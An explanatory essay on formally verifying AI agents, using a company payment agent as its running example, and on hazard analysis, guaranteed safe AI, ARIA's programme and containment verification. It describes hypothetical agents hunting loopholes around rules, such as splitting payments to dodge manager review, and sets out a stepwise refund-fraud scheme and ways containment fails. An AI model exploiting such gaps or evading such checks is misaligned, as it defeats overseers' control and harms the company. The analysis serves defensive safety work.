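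The theorem is correct, but it does not support Hasan's further conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. The statement is unprovable because of its second half, which says that the case has high complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a proof system cannot establish high complexity, with or without a policy. The guard only needs to prove the first half, that the case complies. Suppose the agent proposes a $400 payment with 10,000 random digits in the reference field. The request has very high complexity, but the guard can still verify that $400 is no more than $500. Hasan advises requiring a proof for each individual case instead of looking for one method that covers them all, and his theorem gives no reason to think that this would fail.

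Gumbau Mezquita claims more broadly that no algorithm can certify the safety of a truly general AI infallibly, completely and in reasonable time. He adds that no algorithm can decide in advance whether a safe system will stay safe after it modifies itself. His proofs assume that the AI can carry out any computation, has unlimited memory and may rewrite itself in any way a program can. They also require the verifier to work for every such system. He concedes that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, though it may take impossibly long in the worst case. He writes that whether a particular system ever fails is an empirical question that no general theorem can settle.

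These assumptions exclude the company's arrangement. Its proof is about the guard and covers every payment the agent might propose. The proof remains valid even if the agent rewrites itself, provided that the agent cannot also rewrite the guard. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI, because it has to represent everything the AI might do. The guard does not have to represent all of that, because it only has to recognise forbidden payments.

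He also proves that a system can always evade a verifier that inspects a finite sample of its behaviour, by behaving well on the sample and badly elsewhere. This is a serious point about testing, but it doesn't extend, as he claims, to every verifier that finishes in finite time. His reason is that no such verifier can inspect infinitely many cases, but a proof about code can cover them without inspecting each one. The four-step proof of the daily limit took half a page and covered sequences of requests of any length.

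### Refusing whatever nobody has proved

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argues for provably safe AI, replies that people do not need to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design their systems to be verifiable. An untrusted AI could submit each program with a proof that it meets the specification, and a small trusted checker would reject any program whose proof failed. The halting problem would then cause the checker to reject some programs that meet the specification, but not to accept any that violate it.

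Pérez-Acle's own final theorem supports this reply. He separates the programs that a gatekeeper *must* admit from those that it *may* admit. The gatekeeper does its job if

programs it must admit ⊆ programs it admits ⊆ programs that obey the rule,

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can achieve this exactly when some set between the two ends has a membership test that always finishes. If the company insisted on admitting every safe program, there would be no such set. But it only needs to admit the scripts that it uses, such as the monthly payment run and the refund batch.

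Its engineers could, for example, accept only scripts that go through a list of invoices once and use a few fixed comparisons to decide whether to pay each one. Software can check that a script has this form and that its comparisons follow the rules. Requiring only that every script eventually finishes would not be enough. Given invoice number *n*, a script could run M for *n* steps and send a forbidden payment if M has stopped by then. This script finishes on every invoice, but determining whether it ever sends the payment means determining whether M ever stops, which is the halting problem again.

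Engineers already use such gatekeepers. Linux's eBPF verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, and the Ethereum blockchain limits how much computation each transaction may use.

A strict test rejects some useful programs, and a crude one can reject many. Pérez-Acle took every model of a certain simple kind with three, four or five states and applied a crude test that admits a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The test never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five. For confidentiality, a test that admitted only models that publish nothing accepted 35.3% of the compliant ones at the smaller size and 10.9% at the larger. At the company, the equivalent would be to ban every script that both reads bank details and sends email, including one that checks account numbers against invoices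 and separately sends delivery reminders.

These figures measure how blunt the tests are, not a loss that the theorems make unavoidable. A gatekeeper that accepts proofs can admit many more programs, and AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Gumbau Mezquita objects that an AI under such a regime could not take a legitimate action if the proof was too long for the checker to accept. That is true, but the AI can often change the program to make the proof easy. For example, if the Goldbach script checks for a manager's confirmation immediately before sending the money, it obeys the payment rule whether or not the conjecture is true, and the proof takes a few lines.

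The reply is less convincing for the AI itself. Nobody designed a large trained network to be verifiable, so a company that refused to run anything unproved would have to refuse the model that runs its agent. The reply also assumes that refusal is harmless, but refusing a script can block a payment the company needs to make, such as its insurance premium.

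## Failures that no rule anticipated

A guard that recognises every breach of its rules still cannot stop a harm that no rule covers. The third premise therefore also depends on how well people can list in advance the ways an agent might cause a loss. For example, none of the company's 10,000 rules covers the email that commits the company to a supplier's price for three years. Safety engineers have developed methods for avoiding such omissions.

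### Two ways to list hazards

A *hazard* is a state or event that can lead to harm. *Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) looks for hazards one component at a time. Analysts divide the system into parts, note each part's purpose, and ask how it could fail, what might cause the failure and what would happen next. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which analysts also score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to set the order of priority, which can push a rare disaster down the list. In an analysis of a car's braking system, an attacker imitating a sensor scored 5 for severity but only 15 out of a possible 125 overall.

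*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has been developing since 2004, allows for accidents in which every component works as designed. Analysts draw a diagram showing which parts of the system control which others, and then ask four questions about every command in it. For the agent's command to pay a supplier, the answers might include these:

- What if the agent doesn't pay when it should? The company's insurance lapses.
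- What if it pays when it shouldn't? A fraudster gets the money.
- What if it pays at the wrong time or in the wrong order? The company pays for goods before anyone has inspected them.
- What if it stops too soon or carries on too long? A monthly payment continues after the contract has ended.

The analysts then work out how each of these could happen. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, writes that the method can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development that people used to discover only once a system was in use. The questions probably make people consider cases they would otherwise skip, but analysts ask them only about commands in the diagram. If nobody has drawn emails to suppliers as a way of spending money, they won't consider the three-year price. An FMEA could easily miss it too, because the obvious ways for an email program to fail are losing a message or sending it to the wrong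 person. Proofs don't help with this. *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (2022) points out that engineers can formally verify a model of a design that is still unsafe, if the model leaves out a dangerous scenario.

### How much the methods find

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared these two methods with fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. Three groups, with 21 students in total, used each method on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. On average, STPA produced 44% of the safety requirements that the groups reported, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA also took the longest, at 116 minutes against 94 and 88 for the other two. The three shares add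 up to 100%, so they rank the methods against each other but do not measure how many requirements all three missed.

Sulaman and colleagues found a smaller difference when one analyst applied STPA and another applied FMEA to the same automatic braking system. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, of which 30 were distinct. Each list lacked at least eight hazards that were on the other. For example, the FMEA list omitted braking when there was nothing to avoid, and the STPA list omitted an attacker imitating a sensor. Some of this may be due to the analysts rather than the methods, but either way the company would do well to have two people use two methods.

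The overlap between two lists can also be used to estimate what both of them missed. Biologists estimate an animal population by tagging some animals, releasing them and seeing what share of a second catch has tags. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, did the same with the hazard lists of two contractors competing for a British defence contract. At the end of the assessment, the contractors had listed 40 and 41 hazards, of which 35 matched. The second contractor had found 35 of the first one's 40, so if it found the same share of all hazards, the total would be

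40 × 41 / 35 ≈ 46.9.

Together the contractors had listed 46, so by this estimate they had missed only about one. Halfway through the assessment, the same calculation had suggested they were missing about eleven.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that no hazard is harder to find than another. Suppose there were 60 hazards: 40 obvious ones, each of which a contractor has a 95% chance of finding, and 20 obscure ones with a 5% chance each. Each contractor would list about 39, and about 36 would be on both lists. The formula would give a total of about 42, and the contractors would think they had found nearly every hazard when they had missed about 18. These invented lists look much like the real ones, so the real overlap cannot rule out a similar number of obscure hazards. The two contractors also followed the same safety standard and used similar techniques, which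 makes shared blind spots more likely.

A more demanding test compares a list of hazards with real accidents. Caseley and colleagues cite experiments by Suokas on HAZOP, a method in which a team asks how each part of a design could deviate from its intended behaviour. HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards in accident reports. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Even accident reports are an incomplete standard, because they leave out hazards that have not yet hurt anyone.

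None of these methods includes a step to establish that its list is complete. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives guidance on writing safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lists the difficulty of justifying completeness as one of the objections that can defeat an argument based on hazard analysis.

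### Unknown scenarios in car safety

ISO 21448, a car industry standard, explicitly allows for incomplete lists of hazards. It covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them is broken, for example because their software misperceives the surroundings (ISO, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022).

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains how the standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios explicitly. They cannot do this for the unknown ones, so they must use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk from them is acceptably low. They can look for these scenarios by varying the details of a scenario, systematically or at random,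 until the car does something dangerous. Before release, the manufacturer must also plan how to monitor cars on the road, because new hazards may still turn up.

A manufacturer following this standard can admit that it hasn't thought of everything, but it has to show that whatever it missed rarely causes harm. That is also a more realistic aim for the company than anticipating every failure. But *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazards have a "heavy tail", meaning that a large share of the risk comes from a great many rare situations, finding enough of them may cost more than anyone can afford. Suppose that 10,000 odd situations each make the agent lose money, and that each occurs once in 10 million actions. Together they cause a loss about once in every 1,000 actions. Finding and fixing 100 of them would reduce that rate by only 1%.

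### Sound rules that do harm together

Two functions can each be safe and still create a hazard in combination. ISO's example is a parking brake that comes on while the car is driving itself. Besides their 49,995,000 pairs, the company's 10,000 rules form this many triples:

10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 / 6 ≈ 167 billion.

With 10,000 rules, one person working full time would need almost seven million years to review every combination of three rules at five minutes each. Each additional rule adds 10,000 pairs and about 50 million triples.

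Here are two rules that a sensible manager might approve:

- A customer who cancels an order within 14 days gets a full refund.
- If the card that a customer paid with no longer works, the refund may go to a bank account that the customer names.

A thief can use them together:

1. The thief orders goods for $400 with a stolen card and cancels the next day, before the company ships anything.
2. By then the card's owner has reported the theft and the bank has blocked the card. The thief asks for the refund to go to another account.
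3. The guard checks that the order is less than 14 days old, that the card no longer works and that the company has not already refunded the order. All of this is true, and $400 is below the limit for a manager's confirmation, so the guard allows the payment.
4. A month later the card's owner disputes the original charge, and the bank takes $400 back from the company.

The company received $400 once and paid it out twice. The money would have gone back to the stolen card if the company had only the first rule, and the thief would have needed another reason for the company to owe a refund if it had only the second.

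A solver makes the number of combinations less of an obstacle, because it can consider all the rules at once. Suppose the engineers use it to prove that the company never refunds a customer more than it has received from them. The proof succeeds, because the company has received $400 when it sends back $400. The solver would find the flaw only if someone had specified that banks can reverse card payments. Automated checks can therefore search billions of combinations, but they cover only the harms and events that people have already described.

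The company can also narrow its search for harmful combinations of rules. Its guard blocks every payment that no rule permits, so adding prohibitions can make it block too much but never make it allow a payment it would otherwise have blocked. When the guard allows a harmful payment, the cause lies in the permissions and exceptions, such as the one about cards that no longer work. If only 500 of the 10,000 rules are permissions or exceptions, they form 124,750 pairs, which one reviewer could check in about five years and a team of ten in six months. But even a prohibition that works perfectly can affect what the agent tries next.

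### When the agent searches for gaps

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device that resets time until a requested outcome happens. A user in a wheelchair wants to save their mother from a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. A human rescuer would never consider such plans, so it wouldn't occur to anyone to forbid them. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes everything the wisher cares about.

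He added a note in 2024 because people were citing the essay as a claim that an advanced AI would fail to understand human values. He wrote that the essay was about how complicated an AI's goals would have to be, not about what an AI could understand. An AI could understand human values and still not act on them.

Yudkowsky's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, on Arbital, describes a related problem that arises when programmers keep adding prohibitions. An AI whose goal is to make people happy considers giving them heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it considers cocaine, then a new drug not on any list, then paying people to administer the drugs, then an advertising campaign. Each plan resembles the last because a small change avoids the penalty and keeps what made the plan attractive.

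The same thing could happen with invoices. Suppose the agent's only goal is to settle as many invoices as possible by Friday, and managers are slow to confirm payments above $500. Its options, with invented results, are:

| Plan | Invoices settled by Friday |
|---|---|
| Split each large payment into parts below $500 | 95 |
| Ask suppliers to split their large invoices | 93 |
| Pay $499 now and promise the rest in writing | 90 |
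| Wait for a manager | 60 |

If the company forbids the first plan, the agent chooses the second, and if the company forbids that too, the agent chooses the third. The agent will wait for a manager only when the rules forbid every plan it can find that settles more than 60 invoices, including plans nobody at the company has imagined.

Arbital lists three conditions for this kind of failure. The AI must choose actions for their consequences, or search in some similar way. Its surroundings must be too complicated for anyone to list every plan that resembles a forbidden one. Noughts and crosses is simple enough for a programmer to check every square, so a ban on the centre square has no loopholes. Finally, the AI must lack a complete account of what people value.

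The argument also assumes that the AI's goal conflicts with the purpose of the rules. The agent in the table gains by avoiding managers because it counts only settled invoices. If it also wanted someone to check large payments, it would have no reason to split them. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a related point in a comment on the Arbital page. He agreed that telling an AI to maximise something while ruling out bad solutions one by one "looks totally doomed". But he thought reasonable people mostly wouldn't build such systems, so he took the argument as a reason to reject that design.

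Nobody writes a goal like this into a language model, so only tests can show how often a model's aims conflict with the limits around it. In the simulated airline desk that Yu and colleagues used, the agent often broke its written policy. That is weak evidence of a conflict, because the agent may have misread the policy. Arbital cites human behavior instead, noting that when a law bans a profitable practice, businesses very often switch to a similar one that is barely legal. But those businesses still want the money, so they already have the conflict that the argument assumes.

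An agent that searches for gaps also undermines the statistical approach of the car standard. A particular gap might affect one in 10 million ordinary payments, but the agent could find it on the first day and use it every day afterward. The standard does not cover cybersecurity threats or deliberate abuse, so even car makers have to deal with intelligent opponents another way.

### Permitting only listed actions

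Arbital recommends listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. The agent can take any action the engineers forget to prohibit, but if they forget to permit one, the agent can't take it, and someone will probably complain that a bill has not been paid. The company's guard already works this way for payments. If it had also done so for promises made by email, the agent could not have accepted the three-year price.

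This is a large improvement, but it depends on how much each permission covers. "Send an email to a supplier" is one entry on a list but covers every possible message, including one that tells a supplier what its competitor charges. The company could let the agent choose only from 20 approved messages, with blanks for dates and invoice numbers. A manager could review all 20 in an hour, but the agent could no longer answer unusual questions, and answering them may be why the company wanted an AI.

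Harmless actions can also add up to a harmful sequence. Suppose the agent may order office supplies for up to $450 from an approved shop and pay when they arrive. If it spends the full $450 on each of 250 working days, the company pays $112,500 for supplies it doesn't need. Each order is permitted, everything ordered arrives, and each day's spending is far below the $5,000 limit. Listing permitted sequences instead is impractical, because 50 actions can form about 10³⁴ different sequences of 20 steps.

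An annual budget for supplies would solve this problem, and engineers could prove that the guard enforces it over every sequence of actions. But someone would first have to think of the budget, and also of sequences that harm the company in non-financial ways, such as sending the same customer a hundred polite reminders.

### Training the agent to share the rules' purpose

If the agent wants what the rules are meant to achieve, it has no reason to look for gaps in them. When it notices that splitting a payment would avoid a manager's review, it can report the gap instead of using it.

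*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* helps to explain why training that changes an AI's goal could work better than adding prohibitions. A banned behaviour probably ranked highly under the AI's goal, and the ban leaves that ranking mostly unchanged. Changing the goal could lower the ranking of a whole family of similar plans, including plans that nobody has listed.

But the company would then be relying on the agent's aims, for which it has only evidence from tests, because its proof covers only the guard. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that if a wish-granting device shared a person's values, the person wouldn't need to spell out a wish at all. That is too strong for the company, because even a well-meaning agent can misread an invoice, and the guard would still catch some of those mistakes. An agent that wants to protect the company's money might also lack foresight and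 accept the three-year price because it looks like a bargain.

### Making harmful plans hard

Another reply is that rules only need to make harmful plans harder or less rewarding than honest ones, even if some gaps remain. In the invoice example, if new rules slow every workaround until none settles more than 60 invoices, the agent will do best by waiting for a manager. On this view, each loophole people close is progress, much like fixing a bug, and being able to imagine another loophole doesn't show that an AI could use it.

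Adding rules can reduce the risk of harm even if each rule misses many harmful plans. Suppose each of ten rules independently stops half of all harmful plans, so that only one plan in 1,024 gets past all ten. An agent that can try 1,000 plans still has about a 62% chance of finding one that works, but with 20 such rules its chance falls to about 0.1%. To get back to 62%, it would have to try about 1,000 times as many plans.

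The calculation assumes that the safeguards are independent, but for unforeseen failures they usually aren't. Even if all of the company's payment rules were excellent, none would apply to an agent that accepts a price by email, and adding more payment rules would not help.

Limits that apply whatever the agent does are more useful here. The company could keep only $5,000 in the account that the agent can reach, switch the agent off every evening, and tell its suppliers in writing that no email from the agent is binding. The first measure caps what the agent can take from the account, whether through a fraudulent refund or a trick that nobody has thought of. The third covers every email that might create a debt, however the agent words it. Such limits have drawbacks. A supplier with a bill for $8,000, for example, will have to wait for a person to pay it. Each limit also prevents only some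 kinds of harm. Capping the account balance does not stop the agent from sending a customer's bank details to a stranger.

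## Proofs about the world and proofs about the AI's outputs

The argument's fourth premise is that the specification's assumptions about the AI and the world hold in use. How much the engineers have to assume depends on what the company wants to prove. They can prove that the guard never sends more than $5,000 a day while assuming very little about customers, banks or managers, but to prove that the company can always pay its staff, they have to assume a lot about all of them.

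Researchers have proposed both kinds of proof for AI. In *guaranteed safe AI*, engineers describe the AI's surroundings mathematically and try to prove what will happen there. In *containment verification*, they assume nothing about what the AI will choose to do, and prove only which outputs the software around it can let through.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. Each approach combines a safety specification with a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a *verifier*, which produces checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Without a world model, engineers can prove only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but people usually care about what those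 outputs cause.

Suppose the company's main account holds $60,000 on Monday morning, and the payroll takes $40,000 from it early on Friday, before the agent starts work. The three parts might look like this:

- **World model:** The guard takes at most $5,000 a day out of the account, as the engineers have already proved. Customers may pay in any amount, including nothing. Nothing else changes the balance before the payroll runs.
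- **Safety specification:** The account holds at least $40,000 when the payroll runs.
- **Verifier:** A program checks this proof. From Monday to Thursday the guard sends at most 4 × $5,000 = $20,000, and customers pay in at least $0, so the balance on Friday is at least $60,000 − $20,000 + $0 = $40,000.

The proof covers every amount customers might pay, so it does not need to predict what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way more generally. A highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general AI, and probably nobody could read it. Engineers can instead specify a range of things a person might do and have the verifier check all of them.

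This proof is valid, but its world model is wrong. Banks can reverse card payments, which made the refund fraud possible, so the agent's spending is not the only thing that changes the balance. Suppose customers have paid $90,000 by card in recent months. If the engineers assume that any part of that sum could be reversed, the account could be empty by Friday even if the agent spent nothing, and no guard could satisfy the specification.

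To get a useful result, the engineers need probabilities. Suppose reversals have exceeded $2,000 in only one of 100 weeks. If the engineers cut the agent's limit to $4,500 a day, they can prove that the payroll is safe with at least 99% probability, as long as future weeks resemble past ones. Much of the debate about guaranteed safe AI is over how often there is such a compromise between a model that allows for too many possibilities to be useful and one that leaves out something important.

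### How strong the guarantees are

Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British research programme based on the approach, says that it requires only a measurable level of risk and that the specification can include probabilities. This was a reply to critics, who sometimes describe the approach as promising a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proof that the AI always meets the specification, a proof that the probability of a violation is below some figure, or an estimate that approaches the right answer as the verifier gets more computing time.

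"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Only levels 8 and above count as strong. Ordinary testing is at level 1 or 2. At level 8, testers can at least calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour they have not yet covered.

World models have their own scale, from 0 to 5. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have checked the whole model, and at level 4, engineers have proved that it is a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

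All of these guarantees are relative to the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for its errors. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and engineers have proved that the AI is safe in the model for *n* steps. The probability that it is safe in reality is then at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

If ε is 0.1% and the agent makes 20 payments a day, this comes to 98% for one day but only 0.7% for a year of 250 working days. After a year, the proof therefore provides almost no assurance, although the low figure doesn't mean that disaster is almost certain, because many of the model's errors may be harmless.

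Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying an AI for a limited period and then requiring that it be verified again. They also want a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong, and a backup system that can take over safely. In the payroll example, a monitor could stop the agent's payments as soon as a bank reversed a charge, since the model doesn't include reversals.

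A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, objected that a monitor would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The objection is fair to the word "guaranteed", but not to the monitor, which covers cases the guarantee does not. A newsletter on the subject also dropped the name. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) explains that "guarantee" doesn't suggest several imperfect layers of defence, usually pictured as slices of Swiss cheese.

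### Proofs down to the hardware

The physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a more ambitious proposal in 2023, which Dalrymple and colleagues include in the family. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to start with simple devices, such as sensors, memory chips and processors, each with a proof from physics that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Engineers would then build larger systems from these devices and base the proofs about the systems on the proofs about the devices. For the company's guard, this could take the hardware out of the trusted base, although the proofs would still assume that the physical model included anything that could flip a bit in `total`.

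Tegmark and Omohundro also want to replace trained networks with ordinary programs wherever possible. An AI would write the program, or extract it from a trained network, and engineers would verify the result. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubted that explicit programs could compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. A short program could do part of the company agent's job, such as matching an invoice to an order by its number, but nobody has written one that can make sense of a supplier's rambling complaint.

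### Physics, biology and starting conditions

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* identifies two critiques as the most substantive: the talk by Hatfield-Dodds and an essay by Andrew Dickson. Dickson mainly objects that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a symbolic description of the physical world good enough to support strong guarantees. NASA's engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the program would run as designed, not that the landing would succeed. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in a Mars mission, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

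Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. In 2022, a leading simulation of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified bacterium. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, all more complicated than that bacterium, and a virus may take years to cause harm.

A simulation also requires data on its starting conditions. Researchers at Google and Harvard mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take up about 1.4 billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, noting that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation.

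Omohundro replies that physicists already have a complete theory of the forces that matter in everyday life, and that engineers can often prove what a system will do without simulating it. His example is an oscillator, such as a weight on a frictionless spring. If the weight has mass *m* and speed *v*, and the spring has stiffness *k* and is stretched by a distance *x*, then the energy

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

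never changes. Since ½*mv*² cannot be negative, ½*kx*² is never more than *E*, so the distance *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*), however long the weight keeps bouncing. The energy is an invariant, and the reasoning closely resembles the proof of the daily limit.

This is a good reply for machines, because engineers can design a machine to have a convenient invariant. But nobody designed the human body to have one, and no known invariant limits what a new virus can do to it.

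Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They point out that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee rather than a false one. But engineers can only include the uncertainty they know about. If they forget that banks can reverse card payments, they will be confident in a model that leaves reversals out.

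Their next argument is that an AI able to carry out an elaborate plan against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI would only have to predict the results of one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan. The AI's model of the world might also be in a form that nobody can check.

Finally, they argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and that person's time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. The payroll example partly supports both views. An accountant who read "Nothing else changes the balance" would probably think of card reversals, but might have thought of them just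 as quickly if asked how the account could run out of money.

Dickson also expected AI to be of little help with these problems until it was far beyond human ability. AI has since become very good at writing proofs, so the verifier is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2024, but writing better proofs does not provide the missing measurements of cells.

### The argument about DNA

The sharpest disagreement concerns machines that make DNA to order. Someone could use such a machine to build a dangerous virus, so Tegmark and Omohundro proposed machines that provably cannot build one. Hatfield-Dodds understood them to mean that the machine must prove each sequence safe for humans. He said such proofs would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't even know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

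Omohundro replied that they had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably refuse to make any others:

made(*x*) ⇒ *x* is on the approved list.

Proving this takes no biology, because the proof concerns only the machine's output. Drawing up the list does take biology, and no proof checks that work. Similarly, the company's engineers can prove that the agent pays only approved suppliers without proving that any of those suppliers is honest. The list also delays some harmless research, since a researcher with a new and harmless sequence has to wait for the board.

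This reply answers the objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, but not to every proposal in the family. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that would verify that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a set limit. It would rely on a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, the kind of model that Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson say nobody can build yet.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

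The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original 2024 plan was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that such AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper.

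The programme has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled plans to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme, because he now expected ordinary leading models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She also reported that £18 million had moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof.

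As of December 2026, the programme is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists active research on the mathematics behind world models, including a project at Oxford on certifying AI agents in the world. In an earlier project, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of what they do, which gives some idea of the labour needed to build such models. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

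ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure to build world models, so the change is weak evidence that the critics were right. Still, most of the programme's practical work is now on software and hardware, where engineers can give a precise description of the system because people made it.

### Leaving the AI out of the model

Containment verification avoids most of the modelling. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when the controls lose power. The rods don't depend on the rest of the reactor working correctly, and Moon and Varshney want a safeguard that doesn't depend on the AI's good behaviour. Their proof is about the *agentic framework*, the ordinary program that takes a model's output and turns it into actions. For the company, the method would have four steps:

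1. The engineers fix a set of *typed actions*, such as `Pay(supplier, amount, invoice)`, `SendEmail(recipient, text)` and `Stop`. Each type specifies what information an action contains. Nothing the agent produces has any effect until the software has turned it into one of these.
2. They treat the AI as able to return any action of these types, with any values, in any order. Working in Dafny, Moon and Varshney declare the AI as a procedure with no code inside it, so the verifier has to allow for every possible result. The proof then covers a helpful agent, a confused one and one that is trying to rob the company.
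3. They write a policy on external effects. When the agent returns a `Pay` action, either a payment goes out or nothing happens, and the policy states which payments may go out.
4. They prove that the software never produces an effect that the policy forbids.

The theorem needs a little notation. At step *i*, the software is in state *s*ᵢ, which includes its records. The AI returns action *a*ᵢ, and the software produces an effect *e*ᵢ, which may be "nothing happens", and moves to state *s*ᵢ₊₁. The policy Π is a condition on these four things. For large payments it might be:

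if *e*ᵢ is a payment *p*, then amount(*p*) ≤ 500 or the records in *s*ᵢ show a manager's confirmation of *p*.

The theorem states that, for every possible sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, … and every way the software can respond,

Π(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) is true for all *i* ≥ 0.

Engineers can prove that software obeys a policy in two steps. First, they write a simple model of the software and prove that the model obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. The model might contain only a list of confirmations and a running total, while the real program also has databases, error messages and logs. Second, they prove that the software *refines* the model. This means that the two start in matching states, that the model can match every step of the software with a step for the same action, and that the software's step obeys the policy whenever the model's does.

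The proof is by induction on the steps of any run of the software. The software and the model start in matching states, so the software's first step has a matching step in the model, and the two steps lead to matching states again. The same is then true of the second step, the third and so on. By the first condition, every step of the model obeys the policy, so by the second, every step of the software does too. Moon and Varshney have checked this argument in Dafny.

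The theorem therefore still holds if the company switches to a smarter agent, whereas guarantees based on testing require new tests for each model.

### Effects that bypass the interface

The theorem is about the effects in the engineers' description. To apply it to a real agent, Moon and Varshney must also assume that every external effect available to the agent passes through the typed actions and appears in the description. They call this assumption *effect exclusivity*. Sankar and colleagues require the same of their guard.

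The assumption fails if the agent can also open a web browser in which an employee is logged in to the bank, or if it can exploit a bug in the operating system. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux that let users gain privileges they should not have and went unnoticed for nearly ten years. They recommend running the verified software inside a sandbox, so that a bug in one layer does not immediately expose everything.

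A badly chosen action can also make the guarantee almost useless. If the engineers add `RunCommand(text)`, which runs any command on the server, every effect might still pass through the interface as required, but the policy would have to distinguish safe commands from dangerous ones, and a command can start a program that does almost anything. The guarantee is strongest when there are few actions and each does something narrow.

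This is still an assumption about the world, but the company can largely make it true. It can remove the browser, block the server's other network connections and keep the bank's password where only the guard can read it. It has no comparable way to make customers or viruses behave as a model predicts.

### The PocketFlow result

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for building agents. In the experiment, its interface had four types of action. The policy let the agent read files only inside one folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny verified that the framework's main loop obeys this policy for every sequence of actions, then translated the verified program into Python. When they fed the Python version a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted effects.

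Two Claude models wrote the specification, the simple model and the proof. The whole process ran four times across two example agents, and Dafny accepted every final proof, checking each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

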